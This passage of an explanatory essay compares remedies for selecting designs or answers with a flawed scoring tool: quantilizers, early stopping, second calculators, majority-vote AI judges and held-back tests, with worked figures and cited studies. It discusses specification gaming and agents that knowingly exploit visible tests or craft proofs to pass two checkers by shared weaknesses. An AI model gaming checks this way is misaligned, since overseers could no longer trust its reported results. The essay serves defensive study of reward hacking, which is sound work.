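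For the bracket planner's calculator, e is one in a million. If q is one in a thousand, the risk is at most 0.000001/0.001, or 0.1 percent, compared with 63 percent for the top-scoring design in a million. To achieve this, the planner can score a million designs and choose at random among the best thousand. On average, one of those thousand has a false score.

The drawback is that the chosen design is worse when the tool is right. The next table is based on the assumptions that true quality is normally distributed, that the fault is equally likely to affect good and bad designs, and that false scores rank above all correct ones.

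| Top fraction q | Chance of picking a tool error | Average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 2.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.36 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3.92 |
| 0.001% | 10% | 4.05 |
| 0.0001% | 100% | 0 |

With an exact tool, the best of a million designs would average about 4.9, so a planner that sets q at 0.1 percent gives up almost a third of that. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 percent raises average quality by only 0.13 but multiplies the risk by ten, which is a poor trade if a bad bracket can injure someone.

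*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar guarantee for an agent that chooses at random among all options above a threshold. Suppose a million designs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and at most one score is false. The theorem sets the threshold at 99.9, which about 1,000 designs pass. Even if the design with the false score is worthless, the average true value of the chosen design is at least 99.8.

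These guarantees depend on randomness. An agent could instead subtract a penalty for unusual designs and take the highest total, but *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent still tends to settle on one fixed candidate. If the tool overrates that candidate by enough, the penalty does not help. The same post explains that Taylor's guarantee suits tools that may greatly overrate a candidate but do not greatly underrate one. When a bad choice can do little harm, such as wasting a cheap prototype, taking the top score can have the better guarantee.

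### What the base distribution has to provide

The bound depends on how rare errors are in the base distribution. If that distribution consists of designs from an earlier search with the same calculator, perhaps a tenth of them have false scores. With q at 0.1 percent, e/q is then 100, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1. As with the bridge engineer's shortlist, a generator that never used the tool's scores would be safer.

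Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. A planner that quantilizes 1,000 separate brackets, each with a 0.1 percent risk of choosing a false score, has a 63 percent chance of choosing at least one. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simulated environments where the score was deliberately a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, the task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. People demonstrated each task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations. In all three environments, programs trained to maximize the score got high scores but did badly at the real task,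 where the quantilizers beat them.

Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. One that learned from the top 1 percent of demonstrations clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. One of those was pinball, the only one of the three tasks to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained programs only approximated true quantilizers, which may explain some of the gap. The scores also misrepresented the goal everywhere, so the trial does not measure protection against a tool that is exact on almost every input.

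### Stopping early

Drawing fewer candidates gives nearly the same protection with much less work. By the earlier formula for rare errors, the best of N draws has at most an Ne probability of being a tool error. The best of 1,000 designs therefore has the same 0.1 percent limit on that probability as a quantilizer with q at one in a thousand. Its average quality is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.4 for the quantilizer, but the planner scores 1,000 designs instead of a million.

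Early stopping also works with tools that only accept or reject candidates. Quantilizers are of little use with these tools because all accepted candidates are tied, so choosing among them at random leaves the precision ceiling unchanged. A limit on attempts at least lets the agent report failure on tasks it cannot solve. In Stroebl and colleagues' programming experiments, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer when errors were penalized.

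An agent can undo this benefit through how it uses the attempts it saves. Iyengar simulated a policy that stops work on a programming task at the first accepted program and uses the remaining attempts on unsolved tasks. The policy raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan. But it also concentrates the search on hard tasks, where false acceptances build up. The tests in this simulation rarely accepted wrong programs, and the success rate would not have shown the extra harm from wrong submissions because it counted them the same as no submission.

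To choose a limit, an agent needs to know how reliable the tool is among its highest scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a formula that makes this precise. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates whose score is higher than a fraction u of all scores. The average value of the best of N is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

As N grows, the weights move towards the top of the ranking. For the best of 100, half the weight falls on the top 0.7 percent of candidates. For the best of 1,000, it falls on the top 0.07 percent, so a test on 1,000 randomly chosen candidates would include, on average, fewer than one from that group.

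*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a criterion that estimates, from the scores alone, the risk of drawing too many candidates. It doesn't require knowing which answers are right. The theory behind it compares the upper tails of the scores for right and wrong answers. Even with normally distributed scores, more draws can reduce success if the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough. The experiments agreed with the theory, but the theory covers only problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong.

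An agent can also rely less on the tool at each step of a search. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied language models that wrote solutions step by step while a scoring program kept only the most promising partial solutions. This guided search found more correct answers than unguided sampling with one finished solution per problem, but fewer with 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one type of scorer left the guided search nearly 30 percentage points behind. It fell behind mainly because the scorers ranked wrong partial solutions above all the correct ones, which the search then discarded. Two simple ways of relying less on the scorer helped in preliminary trials.

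### What a second tool adds

A second calculator seems to offer much more protection. Suppose the planner keeps only designs that score well on both, and the second calculator gives a falsely high score to one design in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both overrate the same design is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Among a million designs, the risk of keeping at least one overrated design falls from 63 percent with one calculator to 0.1 percent with two.

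The result depends on how often the second calculator is wrong about a design that the first has already overrated.

| Share of the first tool's errors that also fool the second | Risk among a million designs | Risk among a billion designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 9.5% | almost certain |
| 50% | 39% | almost certain |
| 100% | 63% | almost certain |

A search that uses both scores eliminates every error that only one of the calculators makes and leaves the errors they share. Adaptive search does the same in small steps. The earlier planner added 20 useless features to its bracket because the calculator gave a point for each. If a second calculator also gives points for five of those features, a planner that keeps only changes that raise both scores will end up with only those five.

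Tools with a common origin are the most likely to share errors, as Lean's kernel and lean4lean did in the Collatz case. Using separately written code helps, but an agent or a person who constructs a proof to pass two checkers needs only one weakness in each.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* shows that if at most k sources can be wrong, a majority vote among more than 2k sources is always right, however the agent chose the question. Three calculators are therefore enough if no more than one is ever faulty, but a record of good performance on ordinary questions can't establish that limit.

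### When more votes lower precision

AI judges clearly violate the assumption of independence, since they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar worked out exactly when more votes make this worse. Let T₁ and F₁ be the probabilities that one randomly chosen judge accepts a right answer and a wrong one, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same probabilities for a majority of k judges. If a share p of answers are right, the precision ceiling with k votes is

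pTₖ/(pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ)

This is lower than the ceiling with one vote exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

In words, extra votes lower precision if they raise the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40 percent of answers are right. Every judge accepts the same nine-tenths of the right answers and rejects the rest, so T is 0.9 however many vote. Of the wrong answers, 60 percent are plausible enough that three in four judges accept them, while only one judge in 20 accepts the others. A single judge therefore accepts 47 percent of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60 percent, because it passes all the plausible ones. The ceiling falls from 56 percent with one judge to 50 percent with the panel.

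The same panel can help if voting also makes right answers more likely to be accepted. If 60 percent of judges accept each right answer, a large panel accepts every right answer, and the ceiling rises from 46 to 53 percent even though the panel still accepts more wrong answers than one judge would.

Requiring unanimity is not a reliable alternative. With nine judges who vote independently on each answer, it would raise the ceiling to 93 percent in the first case but lower it to 13 percent in the second, because the nine would almost never all accept a right answer.

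With real judges, extra votes lowered the ceiling on some problems and raised it on others. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2 percent and of right answers by 2.6 percent, which meets Iyengar's condition. Nine votes lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of these problems, although the average ceiling hardly changed. On the science questions in GPQA, nine votes raised the ceiling on 86 percent. Votes also use computation that could have produced more answers. When Iyengar fixed the total budget, always taking nine votes scored 1.7 points below the best plan on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Choosing the number of votes from a small trial with known answers came within 0.1 points of the best plan on both.

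### Keeping one tool out of the search

The planner can also search with the first calculator alone and test only the winner with the second. The size of the search then doesn't affect the second calculator's reliability. If the planner searches a billion designs, the winner almost certainly has a false score, but an independent second calculator that overrates one design in 1,000 will still detect the error 99.9 percent of the time. Using both calculators throughout the same search would leave a 63 percent risk of choosing a design that both overrate.

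This protection lasts only if the planner stops after a rejection instead of testing the next design. Among a billion designs, about 1,000 have false scores, and they fill the top of the ranking. Each time the planner tests another one, the second calculator could wrongly approve it.

| False designs tested with the second calculator | Chance that it passes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
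| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

After 1,000 tests, the planner again faces the risk of a search with both calculators. If it also changes its designs to avoid earlier rejections, it is searching adaptively and may find a shared error much sooner. A better response to a rejection is to look for the first calculator's fault, repair it and search again, although each new round still uses the second calculator again. The reusable holdout limits leakage from repeated use of statistical data, but it doesn't help with a calculator that has a fixed fault.

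A held-back test also corrects for ordinary noise, without needing a prior. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a fresh measurement of the winner averages 2.3, the same as the discounted score, provided its error is unbiased and independent of the first measurement's error. But if the agent remeasures ten equally good finalists and reports the best result, that result is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the new noise, on average.

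*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) uses this principle to estimate how well a robot could do by choosing among several possible actions. The method runs each action three times, selects one based on two of the runs and evaluates it on the third, so a lucky run among the first two cannot inflate the estimate. If all three runs took place in the same faulty simulator, however, the third would repeat the simulator's error, so it cannot replace a check with a separate tool that was not used in the selection.

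The larger, hidden test sets in the programming experiments were a held-back tool. Stroebl and colleagues note that the false acceptances would have gone unnoticed if the same tests had been used both to select and to evaluate the programs. Hidden tests can also catch an agent that knowingly exploits the visible ones, unless the agent learns what the hidden tests contain or both sets have the same weakness.

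### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Route to error it addresses | Main assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian discounting | Blind selection, mainly of ordinary noise | The error model is right and includes any rare, large faults | Exact if the model is right; a related method did well in one trial with learned scorers |
| Quantilizer | Blind selection of rare errors | Errors are much rarer than q in the base distribution | Proved bound of e/q; beat full optimization in three simulated tasks but clearly beat imitation in only one |
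| Early stopping | Blind selection; it also shortens adaptive search | The limit counts every candidate the search effectively covers | Bound of Ne for independent draws; the best limit was often five attempts or fewer in programming trials |
| Second tool used throughout the search | Blind selection of errors that the tools do not share | The tools rarely make the same mistake | Extra judges helped on GPQA and made almost no difference on MATH-500 |
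| Held-back tool | Blind selection and adaptive search; knowing exploitation if the agent cannot learn the tool's faults | Separate errors and very few re-tests | Hidden tests exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted |
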